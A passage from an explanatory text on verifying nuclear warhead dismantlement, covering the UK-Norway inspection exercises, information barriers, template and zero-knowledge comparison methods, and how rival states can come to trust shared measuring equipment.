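The third exercise took place in December 2010 at a site of the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which builds and maintains British warheads. This time the British hosted Norwegian inspectors, some of whom had done similar work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. AWE staff set up mock checkpoints and a storage area in a low-security building that had no connection with real dismantlement. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's report, *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors*, the organisers told the hosts to put security first, behave as if they had little experience of inspections, and respond to requests rather than volunteer help.

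The inspectors had to learn enough about the building to plan later monitoring. In particular, they wanted to identify diversion routes, meaning ways in which a host could remove material unseen, such as a second door or a hatch. They left without identifying any, because they had seen too little of the building:

- The hosts released no floor plans, on the grounds that the layout was part of the site's security.
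- They admitted four inspectors at a time, for at most 75 minutes.
- The inspectors had to stay on marked walkways. They could not approach the walls or look into adjoining areas, and covers hid some of what was in the room.
- The hosts would not say how they moved weapons around the site or where they kept them long term.

Misunderstandings made this worse. The inspectors thought the "storage/receipt facility" was a long-term store, while the hosts meant an area set aside for inspections. The inspectors also took "facility" to mean the room with the container. The hosts meant the whole building, so time spent changing into protective clothing counted toward the 75 minutes.

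The hosts cited safety rules on explosives and radiation to justify the time limit, but they also liked it because short visits were easier to control. An inspector cannot easily tell whether such a limit is needed for safety or just suits the host.

The hosts refused to describe how the container was built, so the inspectors could not judge how well a seal or a radiation detector would work on it. The inspectors did test some seals by picking two sets at random from the hosts' supply, taking one away to pull apart, and watching the hosts fix the other to the container. Both sides lost sight of the second set at some points, which weakened the check.

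According to the UK-Norway Initiative, the inspectors still achieved the objectives of the visit, though with low confidence. That assessment seems generous, because one of their tasks was to think through a strategy for future monitoring, and Norway and the United Kingdom wrote in 2015 that no suitable strategy emerged.

The organisers concluded that a cooperative host helps an inspection and raises confidence. This is plausible, but the exercises alone can't show it, because the site, the task and the nationality of each team changed along with the hosts' attitude. A host who plans to cheat also has good reason to appear cooperative, so the added confidence may be misplaced.

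Other lessons are better supported. The two governments now think that improvised visits have little value, because a cautious host will restrict them heavily. They think the parties should agree on procedures and definitions well before a visit. They also suggest sorting secrets by the reason for keeping them. A host might share details of its fences and guards with inspectors and then change its security arrangements to compensate, but it can't redesign its warheads after a leak.

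### One light for one ratio

Each country built a prototype of the information barrier from a joint design, so neither had to rely on equipment only the other understood. As in the AVNG, a germanium detector fed an electronic unit that showed the inspector only a green or red light. The unit ran on batteries and used ordinary commercial parts. It was modular, so inspectors could ask the host to replace a component and then examine the one removed.

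The first prototypes recognised only cobalt-60. The later version tested whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. This was the AVNG's ratio test with the ratio inverted, but without the AVNG's separate test of mass. Torland had declared only that the Odin was "a plutonium-based atomic bomb", so the designers had no declared mass on which to base a mass threshold. Inspectors therefore could not tell from a green light whether the object was a warhead or a smaller piece of similar plutonium that gave a strong enough signal.

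The team made the test harder in stages. Until 2010, it used substitute materials and ran only parts of the analysis. In autumn 2012, it measured real plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, with inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and had a range of isotope ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate and tested the new version in 2014 on internationally recognised plutonium standards.

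From the results, the team could estimate how often the barrier would pass a bad item or fail a good one under laboratory conditions. The governments' 2015 paper doesn't give these rates. It focuses instead on the difficulty of interpreting the barrier's light when the inspector doesn't know the item's true ratio.

Suppose that repeated readings scatter around the true ratio in a normal bell curve. The chance of a green light is then

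P(green) = Φ((r − t) / σ)

where r is the true ratio, t the threshold, σ the typical size of the error, and Φ the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point. A genuine item whose ratio is one σ above the threshold will fail about 16 per cent of the time. At three σ above, it will fail about once in 740 measurements. An unacceptable item one σ below the threshold will pass 16 per cent of the time, and if the rules allow three attempts and accept any green light, its chance of passing rises to about 40 per cent.

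The barrier therefore has no single error rate, because the rate depends on a number that the host wants to keep secret. An inspector who sees red can't tell whether the item is a fake or a genuine warhead whose ratio is close to the threshold. Setting the threshold far below the ratio of real warheads would prevent most false failures, but it would also allow poorer material to pass, and only the host knows how low the threshold would need to be. The two sides would at least have to agree in advance how many times they could repeat a measurement and how to count the results.

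The project ended in 2016, when the team put its designs, software and performance data on a public website. The team had always described the barrier as a research tool rather than an inspection instrument. In *The Disarmament Laboratory*, Plant (2019) thinks the main difficulty is building equipment that both sides trust, rather than detecting plutonium. He notes that New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, provided only for fairly crude radiation detectors, and only to confirm that no radiation source was present.

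### Trust and confidence

In December 2011, the partners invited officials and experts from 12 non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States to a workshop in London. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop*, the delegates accepted that inspectors could never be 100 per cent confident, and discussed "how much confidence is enough?" without settling on an answer. They warned that real inspections might be more hostile than the exercises, and that people from other cultures might have reached different results.

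Researchers at King's College London then worked with the two governments on exercises in which students played hosts and inspectors. Six took place between 2013 and April 2015, with students from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. There had been eight by November 2016, according to slides published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2016). The students worked at Kjeller in Norway, in buildings associated with a research reactor.

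The researchers distinguished two ideas that people often confuse: confidence, which is a judgement based on evidence such as an unbroken seal, and trust, which is a belief about the other side's motives. Rivals with excellent instruments may still have no trust in each other, and two friendly states may trust each other while having almost no ability to detect cheating. To study how confidence and trust each affect an inspector's verdict, the researchers controlled the technical information the students received and the human factors that might influence trust. They collected the students' reactions through questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and feedback during play.

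Before starting, the students attended lectures and received clear briefings on the rules, so that confusion about the scenario would not distort the results. This was sound experimental design, but it removed the kind of ambiguity that caused so much trouble in 2010. Students also have less at stake than officials whose governments will act on their verdict.

King's was still analysing the data when the two governments reported to the NPT conference in 2015. *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* (Allen, Bowen and colleagues, 2016) expects that protecting secrets will make complete confidence impossible, or at best very hard to reach. If that is right, trust will influence the verdict whether or not the rules allow for it. *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, by Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues, is a book on the same subject.

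Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from the earlier exercises with professionals that inspectors gained confidence when they could isolate the item and keep track of it, understood how the plant normally worked, and had the host's active help. Vague or inconsistent information reduced their confidence. The two governments warn that familiarity can lead inspectors to mistake trust for confidence. This may have happened in their own 2009 exercise, where the teams became friendlier as the work went on and the inspectors declared high confidence in the same report in which they called the hosts' cooperation "exemplary".

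### Research in place of disarmament?

Some critics suspect that governments use verification research to appear to be disarming. Plant, who had given a talk on the barrier project with a Norwegian colleague in 2016, makes this case in detail. Britain's Labour government of the 2000s wanted to keep nuclear weapons, but many in the party did not. In March 2007, more than a quarter of Labour MPs voted against renewing the submarine-based Trident system. Verification research gave ministers something to show these sceptics. Three months after the vote, the foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, said that Britain should become a "disarmament laboratory".

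Plant judges that it had not become one by 2019. The United Kingdom had reduced its arsenal several times but never let outsiders verify the reductions. It spent an estimated £2–3 million a year on this research. Plant puts that at less than 0.01 per cent of government spending on nuclear weapons, but he cites a budget of over £40 billion for ten years, which makes the share about 0.06 per cent.

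Plant also replies to the critics. He thinks the ministers responsible were not committed supporters of nuclear deterrence and made a hard choice reluctantly. The United Kingdom barely publicised its technical exchanges with China and Sweden, which would be odd if publicity were the main aim. Norwegian participants told him that the 2010 exercise convinced them that the security obstacles their British colleagues described were genuine. Before 2007, many people doubted that states with and without nuclear weapons could discuss warhead dismantlement at all without breaking the NPT, but by 2019 such discussions had become normal.

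Norway and the United Kingdom argue that effective verification is a precondition for disarmament, so someone has to develop it before a treaty exists. This justifies the research, but it doesn't explain why the programme stayed so small or why the British reductions went unverified. Plant's criticism is therefore more convincing about results than about motives. He also reports that Britain did far more technical work with the United States than with Norway, because it can legally share weapon information with the United States. For instance, British and American scientists measured retired British warheads as they were dismantled. The exercises with Norway received most of the attention because the government could show them publicly.

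### Larger exercises

The UK also took part in the most realistic rehearsal of the period, this time with the United States. In 2011, at AWE's Burghfield site, the two countries monitored the dismantlement of a detailed mock warhead containing real fissile material and simulated explosives. Even with this realism, events could easily disrupt the participants' confidence in the process, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, which draws on a review of the exercise by Los Alamos scientists.

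In 2015, the United Kingdom, the United States, Norway and Sweden formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. Their main exercise, LETTERPRESS, lasted two weeks in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England, and used the casings and containers of a retired British bomb. The inspectors monitored the withdrawal of warheads from deployment rather than their dismantlement. This addressed the 2009 complaint that custody had started too late, and was closer to what the next arms treaty might require.

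The Quad has been less open than the UK–Norway Initiative. By 2019 it had published no detailed report on LETTERPRESS. It had also replaced its promised "model verification protocol", which might have served as a draft for a treaty, with "model verification strategies". Plant suspects that the British and American governments were more comfortable with the weaker wording.

The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which the United States launched in March 2015, brought in many more countries. It divided dismantlement into 14 steps, largely based on a British idea. Its first phase dealt with a single warhead in isolation, as the UK–Norway exercises had. The second phase covered whole stockpiles and reductions in them, which raised the question of whether a state had declared everything it owned. That question is more political because the answer depends on what a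 state is willing to disclose about its entire arsenal.

More recently, the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation rehearsed the negotiations that have to come before a verified dismantlement. It ran a tabletop exercise in which participants negotiated a system for verifying warheads, with an emphasis on training people from non-nuclear-weapon states. The center's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* notes that no treaty has yet included verification of this kind. Like the participants, real negotiators will therefore have no earlier agreement to copy.

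## How can an item be matched to a reference without reading its secrets?

The AVNG and the UK–Norway barrier ran attribute tests, which check an item for agreed general properties. Suitable plutonium would therefore pass whether or not it came from a warhead. An inspector can instead compare the item with a template, either a stored signature of a genuine warhead or a genuine warhead kept as a reference. If the two match closely enough, the inspector accepts the item as a warhead of the same type.

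Glaser, Barak and Goldston explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that attribute tests are easier to fool than comparisons with a genuine item, because the host knows from the agreed thresholds exactly which substitutions will go unnoticed. If the mass threshold is 2 kilograms, for example, a host can remove almost half the plutonium from a 4-kilogram pit and still pass. Comparing the pit with a genuine one would reveal the missing material, and could also distinguish one type of warhead from another.

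*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2018) divides fakes into isotopic hoaxes, which have the right shape but cheaper material, and geometric hoaxes, which have the right material in a useless shape, such as rough slabs of plutonium. The AVNG's ratio test would catch some isotopic hoaxes but no geometric ones, while a detailed enough template can catch both.

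Templates have drawbacks too. Somebody must store a secret signature or guard a real warhead, whereas an attribute test needs no secret item until the inspection itself. A template is also useless if the reference is a fake.

### A signature on a memory chip

Since 1994, staff at Pantex have used a portable detector to confirm which pit is inside a container, by comparing its gamma-ray spectrum with a certified one. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, designed the detector for domestic use, where nobody had to hide the spectrum from the operator. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, describe a later Sandia system, known as TRIS, that was meant to work with foreign inspectors present. It creates and uses a template like this:

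1. A sodium iodide crystal records gamma rays from the background and then from the reference item. Sodium iodide blurs neighbouring lines together, so it picks up less secret detail than germanium.
2. The processor sorts the counts into 17 broad energy groups and subtracts the background. The 17 results and their uncertainties are the template.
3. The host and the inspector each supply a random number. From these, the processor generates a private key, which it uses to sign the template digitally, and a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. The private key vanishes when the power goes off.
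4. The processor writes the signed template to a memory chip on its secret side, and the public key to another chip on its unclassified side.
5. At a later inspection, the processor checks the signature, measures the new item and compares it with the template.

For the comparison, the processor calculates a score:

χ² = (1/17) × Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Nᵢ is the new reading in energy group i, Tᵢ is the template's value, and σᵢ² is the variation that the designers expect between genuine items. Random variation alone gives a score near 1, and TRIS confirms the item if the score is below 4. σᵢ² includes an allowance for ordinary differences in isotopic make-up. Without this allowance, the system would reject genuine pits, but including it makes cheating slightly easier.

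Neither side can work out the private key from its own random number, so the host cannot sign a replacement template later. The inspector can confirm that the template is unchanged without learning what is in it. Sandia finished a second version of the system in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a third version that keeps the original purpose and the split between a secret and an unclassified side.

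If the template is a signed electronic file, the host cannot reveal just part of it to reassure the inspector. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing the template on a punched card instead. The host measures a warhead in private and punches the counts for 12 energy bands into the card. At the first inspection, a reader calculates the card's hash, and the inspector writes it down. The equipment then has to show that a trusted reference warhead matches the card. After that, an identical hash at each inspection proves that the host is using the same card. A hash could similarly serve as a template for a file of weights.

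The spectrum takes up 288 of the card's 512 bits, and the host fills another 208 with arbitrary padding. Without the padding, an inspector who knew roughly what warhead spectra look like could hash millions of plausible ones and check whether any matched the recorded hash.

The host can also lay a mask with holes over the card to show chosen digits, such as the count in the band that contains the detector's calibration line. The team measured a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball 100 times, at two to three minutes each, and it matched its own template every time. This shows that false alarms are rare when the item doesn't change, but it provides no evidence about hoaxes.

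### Where a genuine reference comes from

Specialists often call the reference item the "golden copy". "You just need to know that one warhead is good," Glaser said in Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). Finding that one good warhead is the initialisation problem, which the UK–Norway exercises left unsolved. An inspector can't solve this problem by measurement because there is no trusted item to compare the first one with.

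The usual way to get a genuine reference warhead is to rely on the host's own interests. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (Hecla and Danagoulian, 2017) describes a version in which inspectors arrive unannounced at a missile base and choose a warhead at random from one of the missiles. The two sides take joint custody of it and move it to the dismantlement site, where it becomes the reference. The warhead should be real because the host's nuclear deterrent depends on having real warheads on its missiles. For greater confidence, the inspectors can take several warheads from different missiles and compare them.

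If a share f of the deployed warheads are dummies and inspectors pick k warheads independently, the chance that all k are dummies is about f^k. With 5 per cent dummies, that chance is one in 20 for a single pick but one in 8,000 for three. If the inspectors pick a mixture of real warheads and dummies, the mismatch will reveal the deception. A host therefore gains little from a few dummies. To have a good chance of deceiving the inspectors, it would have to put dummies on a large share of its missiles, which would weaken its deterrent.

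This is a good argument, but it assumes a lot:

- The state really needs nearly all its deployed warheads of that type to work. This is less certain if it has far more than it thinks deterrence requires.
- The inspectors' choice is truly random. The host must not be able to swap the warhead before the inspectors reach it, or use a safety rule to steer them to another missile.
- Custody remains unbroken from the missile to the measuring room, and for as long as the reference stays in use.
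- The state still deploys the type it is dismantling. Warheads that have been in storage for years may have no deployed counterpart.
- Genuine warheads of one type resemble one another closely enough, despite differences in age and manufacture.

The host also has to let foreigners pick a live weapon from its deployed force. Vavrek and colleagues leave the whole question open because answering it fully would require classified knowledge of how a country moves and stores its warheads.

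Templates are still useful without a golden copy. An inspector can take a template of an item when it enters a store and compare the item with that template before dismantlement. A match is evidence that nobody has swapped the item in between, though it doesn't show that the item was genuine to begin with.

### Comparing items without recording them

Systems like TRIS measure the secret and are designed to contain it. Glaser, Barak and Goldston looked for a way to compare items without ever recording the secret. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, a method of showing that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

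They explain the principle with marbles. A host has two bags and wants to prove that they hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, the host picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. The inspector picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the two buckets in each pair hold the same number. The host then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and the inspector counts those. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number. The inspector knows the totals but not the starting numbers, so the number in the bags stays secret. A host who had rigged one pair would succeed only if the inspector left that pair until last, which is a one-in-ten chance.

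For warheads, neutron counts take the place of marbles. The three scientists published a fuller version in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A beam of fast neutrons passes through the item to a set of detectors. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form an image much like an X-ray, which would be highly secret if anyone recorded it. To prevent this, the host preloads the detectors with the image's complement, a high count where the warhead blocks many neutrons and a low count where it lets most through. The image and its complement add up to the same total everywhere, equal to what the beam would have produced with nothing in the way.

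The detectors must hold one count while another is added to it. In the design that the Princeton team later tested, each detector is a glass tube of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. When a fast neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet boils into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. Inspectors count the bubbles at the end. The detector contains no electronics that could leak or alter the data.

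### Three detectors, step by step

Suppose there are three detectors, and both sides agree on a target of 1,000 bubbles in each. The numbers below are invented averages.

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubbles from neutrons that pass through a genuine warhead (secret) | 400 | 700 | 550 |
| Preload (secret) | 600 | 300 | 450 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
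| Bubbles from neutrons that pass through a dummy | 400 | 900 | 550 |
| Total for the dummy with the same preload | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

The dummy lacks some of the material in front of detector B, so more neutrons get through and the total is too high.

Real counts vary randomly around these averages, following a Poisson distribution, in which the typical deviation is the square root of the average, here about 32. A genuine warhead might therefore produce 1,021, 968 and 1,009. To decide whether the totals are flat enough, the parties can square each deviation from 1,000, divide by 1,000 and add up the results. These three readings score about 1.5. If the parties set the limit at 11.3, a genuine warhead will fail about once in 100 tests, while the dummy scores about 40 from detector B alone.

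The random variation in the counts must not reveal the secret image either. If the host put exactly 600 bubbles into detector A and exactly 300 into detector B, only the neutrons that passed through the warhead would vary, by about √400 = 20 in A and √700 = 26 in B. An inspector who watched enough repeated tests could work out the image from this difference in scatter, even though the averages were the same. The host avoids this by making the preload with a neutron beam too, so that it also varies as a Poisson count. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is itself a Poisson count, so every detector has an average of 1,000 and a typical deviation of about 32, no matter how the total divides between preload and warhead. The inspector learns nothing from these numbers because he could have generated them without measuring the warhead.

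The host prepares the preloads in private, so it can tailor one to the dummy. A preload of 600, 100 and 450 would give the dummy a flat total. To counter this, the inspector randomly assigns a set of detectors to each item. Suppose the host presents the reference warhead and one dummy, with one honest preload and one tailored preload. Half the time, each preload is matched with the item it was made for, and the cheat succeeds. The other half of the time, the preloads are swapped, and the cheat is visible because detector B shows about 1,200 behind the dummy and 800 behind the reference.

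In each new round, the host supplies new preloads and the inspector chooses again. The chance that the cheat survives every round falls quickly, even if some wrong pairings escape notice through random variation:

| Rounds | If the test catches every wrong pairing | If the test misses one wrong pairing in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 17% |
| 5 | 3% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

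Glaser (2015) gave similar figures in a talk at Los Alamos: 50 per cent confidence after the first round and 95 per cent after the fifth.

A subtler host could avoid the gamble by putting 200 bubbles in detector B in both sets. The totals would then be about 900 for the reference and 1,100 for the dummy, whichever way the inspector assigned the sets. Each total is about three typical deviations from the target, so a single round might not reveal the cheating. But over five rounds the totals would be about 4,500 and 5,500 instead of 5,000, and the typical deviation from 5,000 is only 71.

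Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extend the calculation to n items, one of which is the reference. If β is the chance that a wrong pairing passes the test, a cheat survives one round with a probability of at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n)

With ten items and β = 0.1, this is 19 per cent. The host does best by faking either one item or all nine. With nine fakes and nine tailored preloads, the cheat works if the one honest preload lands on the reference, which happens one time in ten. With five fakes, the five tailored preloads would all have to land on the five fakes, which happens one time in 252, the number of ways to choose five items from ten.

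The inspector also chooses the item's angle and the neutron energy, so the host needs preloads ready for every combination on the agreed list. Different angles matter because differently shaped objects can cast the same shadow from one direction.

The secrecy guarantee holds only if the host is honest. When a preload doesn't match the item, the totals reveal part of the difference between them. This helps deter cheating, but an honest host could also leak information by placing a warhead slightly out of position.

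### Cubes of aluminium and steel

Philippe and colleagues tested this comparison at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. A pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under a cover stood in for the warhead. They directed a beam of 14-million-electronvolt neutrons at the cubes and placed seven bubble detectors in a row behind them. Each item took about 40 minutes of beam time, split into ten exposures. They aimed for about 1,200 bubbles per detector.

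The table gives the probability that a genuine item would have produced totals at least as uneven as those observed.

| Item under the cover | Probability for a genuine item |
|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern reversed left to right | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One aluminium cube in place of a steel one | 0.013 |

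The test accepted the genuine pattern and easily detected three of the changes. The last change, the wrong cube, was borderline. That item would have passed under a rule allowing one false alarm in 100, as in the example above. The team suggests repeating the test or tightening the criterion in such cases.

Of the approaches tried on physical objects, this comes closest to a true zero-knowledge comparison, but the experiment did not quite achieve one. The host's image of the reference contains random errors, which then appear in every preload made from it. These errors would not average out over tests of many genuine items, and their size depends on the secret image. The host can make them as small as it likes by measuring the reference for longer.

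A more serious weakness, which Hecla and Danagoulian point out, is that fast neutrons interact in almost the same way with most of the heaviest elements. A host might therefore replace a plutonium pit with depleted uranium, a cheap by-product of enrichment, without changing the image much. Philippe and colleagues propose using several neutron energies to reveal such substitutions, but their experiment used only one energy, one angle and no nuclear material.

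### An encrypting foil

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started from the problem of materials. Nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at certain exact energies and then re-emit them, an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence. Vavrek and colleagues sent a beam covering a broad range of energies through a test object, which removed some of the rays at its own isotopes' energies. The remaining rays struck a foil containing the same isotopes and made it glow at those energies. Lead shielding blocked the detectors' view of the object, so they recorded only the foil. In simplified form, the brightness of a line is

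R ∝ e^(−aD) × (1 − e^(−bX))

where D is the amount of the isotope in the object, X the amount in the foil, and a and b are known constants. The host keeps X secret. An inspector who sees R can't tell whether a faint line comes from a thick object or a thin foil. If the same foil stays in place for the reference and the candidate, however, a change in R means that D has changed.

The mock warheads were plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that represented explosive. In the hoaxes, lead replaced some or all of the uranium, while the total amount of heavy material stayed almost the same. Each measurement took about an hour. Replacing all the uranium with lead changed the uranium signal by 7.9 to 10.7 standard deviations, and replacing half changed it by 4.6. When the team measured a genuine object again the next day, the signal differed by 1.7, mostly because the beam had varied.

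An alarm set at three standard deviations would have been correct every time. The team suggests five if the parties want to avoid false alarms, but the half-lead hoax would have passed at that setting.

Vavrek and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector receives whole spectra. Each spectral line provides another equation relating D and X, and with enough lines an inspector might solve for both. To prevent this, the host can put extra plates of warhead material, of secret thickness, in the beam. The inspector can then calculate only the total amount in the plates and warhead, which is an upper limit on the amount in the warhead. The team left these plates out of the experiment to keep the beam strong. The rest of the spectrum may also contain information, and the team says a thorough analysis of it is vital.

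Real warheads would be harder to measure. The mock-ups had at most 17 grams of material per square centimetre along the beam, compared with 50 to 200 in published warhead models, and the useful lines of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are fainter than those of uranium-238. Some designs would take thousands of times longer to measure with the same equipment. Vavrek and colleagues estimate that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million would need 15 to 20 minutes per view for an all-uranium model, but about five hours for the most difficult plutonium one. Their conclusion that such a facility could verify realistic warheads in under an hour therefore applies only to the easier designs.

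### Slow neutrons and two numbers

Hecla and Danagoulian tried to combine the secrecy of the Princeton approach with MIT's sensitivity to isotopes. They proposed using slower neutrons, with energies of 1 to 10 electronvolts, which uranium and plutonium isotopes absorb at distinctive energies. To hide the pit's shape, the host would put a mask in the beam that was thicker where the pit was thinner, so that every neutron crossed the same total amount of material. The mask could also contain a different mixture of isotopes to hide the pit's composition.

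In simulations, the pit and mask together looked the same as a flat plate, and the method easily detected a hoax made of reactor-grade plutonium. Hecla and Danagoulian claim that this amounts to a physical zero-knowledge proof, although the inspector could still learn an upper limit on the mass. They argue that a limit of 10 kilograms would reveal little to a rival, because a pit of about 6 kilograms would already be critical. The evidence comes only from simulations, which assumed an idealised detector and a perfectly made mask.

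In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested a more limited version in the laboratory. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so a neutron's arrival time indicates its energy. A purpose-built circuit counted only the neutrons that arrived in two agreed time windows, one corresponding to an energy at which uranium-235 strongly absorbs neutrons and the other to energies at which neither uranium isotope has an absorption line. The inspector used these counts to calculate the ratio of the two rates, which falls as the amount of uranium-235 increases.

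The reference was a 0.7-millimetre foil of highly enriched uranium, and the hoax was a 2-millimetre plate of depleted uranium. An encrypting mask, a foil of uranium enriched to about 20 per cent, stood in the beam with the reference. The enriched item gave a ratio of 0.372 ± 0.008 after about three hours of counting over three runs, while the depleted plate gave 0.482 ± 0.016 after about 75 minutes. The difference is six standard deviations.

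This result uses data from two of the three days. On the other day, the neutron generator was unstable, and the team had to correct the readings with a digital instrument that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. The corrected values from that day, 0.382 ± 0.013 and 0.465 ± 0.019, differ by only about 3.6 standard deviations. Excluding a bad day is reasonable in a first demonstration, but treaty partners would have to agree in advance on when a day's data can be excluded.

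The inspector receives far less information than in the fluorescence experiment, but the method isn't strictly zero-knowledge, because the ratio depends on the secret amounts of uranium-235 in the item and the mask. Kowitt and colleagues chose an easy comparison, between uranium at the two extremes of enrichment. They have not yet tested plutonium or geometric hoaxes.

In both this experiment and the fluorescence experiment, the "genuine candidate" was the reference object itself, measured again. The results therefore show that the equipment measures the same object consistently, but not that it would accept a second genuine warhead with slightly different dimensions or age. To find out, scientists would have to measure several real warheads of the same type, which only weapons laboratories can do.

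### Measuring what an inspector learns

Calling a method zero-knowledge or not is a crude way to compare these designs, since some leak much more than others. Macdonald and Kemp proposed their measure of privacy in 2018 partly to make such comparisons possible. It counts how much closer a reading brings the inspector's beliefs to the truth. If the true value of some secret property is θ*, a reading x teaches the inspector

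log₂ [ p₀(θ* | x) / p₀(θ*) ] bits

where p₀(θ*) is the probability that the inspector gave to the true value beforehand, and p₀(θ* | x) is the probability afterwards.

Suppose the inspector considers eight plutonium masses equally likely. A reading that raises the probability of the true mass from one-eighth to one-half gives the inspector two bits of information. A misleading reading that lowers it to one-sixteenth gives minus one bit. The more common measure, how much uncertainty the inspector loses, would count an inspector who became sure of the wrong mass as having learned a great deal, even though that mistake protects the host's secret.

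Averaging this quantity over all possible readings and warheads gives the two-part formula shown earlier for the Black Sea measurements. Macdonald and Kemp call the part that the host can calculate "natural learning", and the part that depends on the inspector's mistaken expectations "corrective learning". Each repeated measurement usually reveals less than the one before, because the inspector already knows part of what it shows. A host can also calculate the leak separately for mass, isotopes and other properties, and give more weight to those it most wants to protect. It would probably keep these weightings secret, since they show what it considers sensitive.

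An ideal version of the Princeton comparison scores zero on both parts of this measure. The totals have the same distribution for every possible warhead, so they are unrelated to the design, and even an inspector with badly mistaken ideas about warheads would predict their distribution correctly. The host therefore doesn't have to guess what the inspector already knows.

The encrypting foils are harder to assess. The formula assumes that both sides understand the measurement perfectly, but a foil protects the warhead because the inspector doesn't know how thick it is. The host would have to treat the foil as another secret property and guess which thicknesses the inspector thinks likely. If the inspector could narrow down the thicknesses, perhaps by knowing which foils the host's workshop can make, the same reading would reveal more about the warhead.

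## How can two rivals trust the same measuring equipment?

Every method described so far works only if the equipment does what both sides think it does. The host needs assurance that the machine will not leak secrets once it has measured a warhead, and the process of getting this assurance is called certification. The inspector needs assurance that the machine reports true results and has no hidden switch, which is called authentication. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, found that after about thirty years of research no information barrier had met both needs. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser describes the inspector's worry that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can get a green light whenever it wants.

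The two needs conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the machine. If the inspector supplies it, the host takes it away to look for hidden transmitters. The inspector then has to authenticate it again, because a rival has had it alone for weeks. But if the inspector does that in private, the host has to repeat its own checks. After the measurement, the inspector would like to take the machine home and open it, but the host can't allow this because a chip inside might still hold the readings.

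The information barrier makes the equipment harder to trust because it also hides faults, as Langner and colleagues found with their prototypes. An inspector facing a rival can't tell whether a red light means a fake warhead, a loose cable or sabotage, or whether a green light is correct.

The United States and Russia have approved each other's radiation detectors under the New START treaty. According to Sandia Lab News, Russian specialists inspected a new American design for 30 days as part of the treaty's approval process. But those detectors only checked for the absence of radiation, so they produced no secret readings and the host had far less to certify.

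### What the weapons laboratories tried

The Trilateral Initiative relied on joint design and testing of the equipment, which Mayhew says the parties intended as a continuing process. Joint work lets everyone understand the circuit diagram, but it doesn't prove that the box in the measuring room matches the diagram or that the chips inside do only what their makers claim. Many information barriers have used commercial parts whose inner workings the manufacturers keep secret, so in some cases neither side could fully check them.

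A second approach was to strip the equipment down. Langner and colleagues specified software with every unnecessary function removed, which leaves less to examine and fewer ways to mishandle secret data. Most later projects had the same aim, but Kütt and Glaser think few achieved it. They list the processors and software in the main prototypes:

| System | Main processor | Clock speed | Software |
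|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET, developed at Brookhaven from the late 1980s | Intel 186 | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| American six-attribute system (shown to Russia in 2000) | Intel 386 and 486 | 25–66 MHz | DOS and Windows |
| Its successor | PC processor | Not given | Windows XP |
| TRIS | 586 | Not given | DOS |
| UK–Norway barrier | ATmega 2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| IBX, built at Princeton in 2015 | Xilinx Zynq | 866 MHz | Linux |

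The six-attribute system needed five computers, four to collect data and one to combine it. Its successor needed only one, but that computer ran Windows XP, and nobody can check every line of its code. The Princeton device had few parts and ran open-source software, but its board had a proprietary processor and circuit design. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes the device as a cheap platform for trying out ideas and says it was not meant for measuring classified items in front of inspectors.

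Inspectors can also choose at random among identical machines. Suppose the host builds ten. The inspector picks one to measure the warhead and takes the other nine home to pull apart. If the host has altered one machine, the cheat works only if the inspector picks that one for the measurement, a one-in-ten chance. This avoids the problem of who handled the machine last, because the machine that measures the warhead stays at the host's site and the inspector takes home only machines that were never exposed to secrets. If the inspector builds the machines, the host can use the same method to look for leaks.

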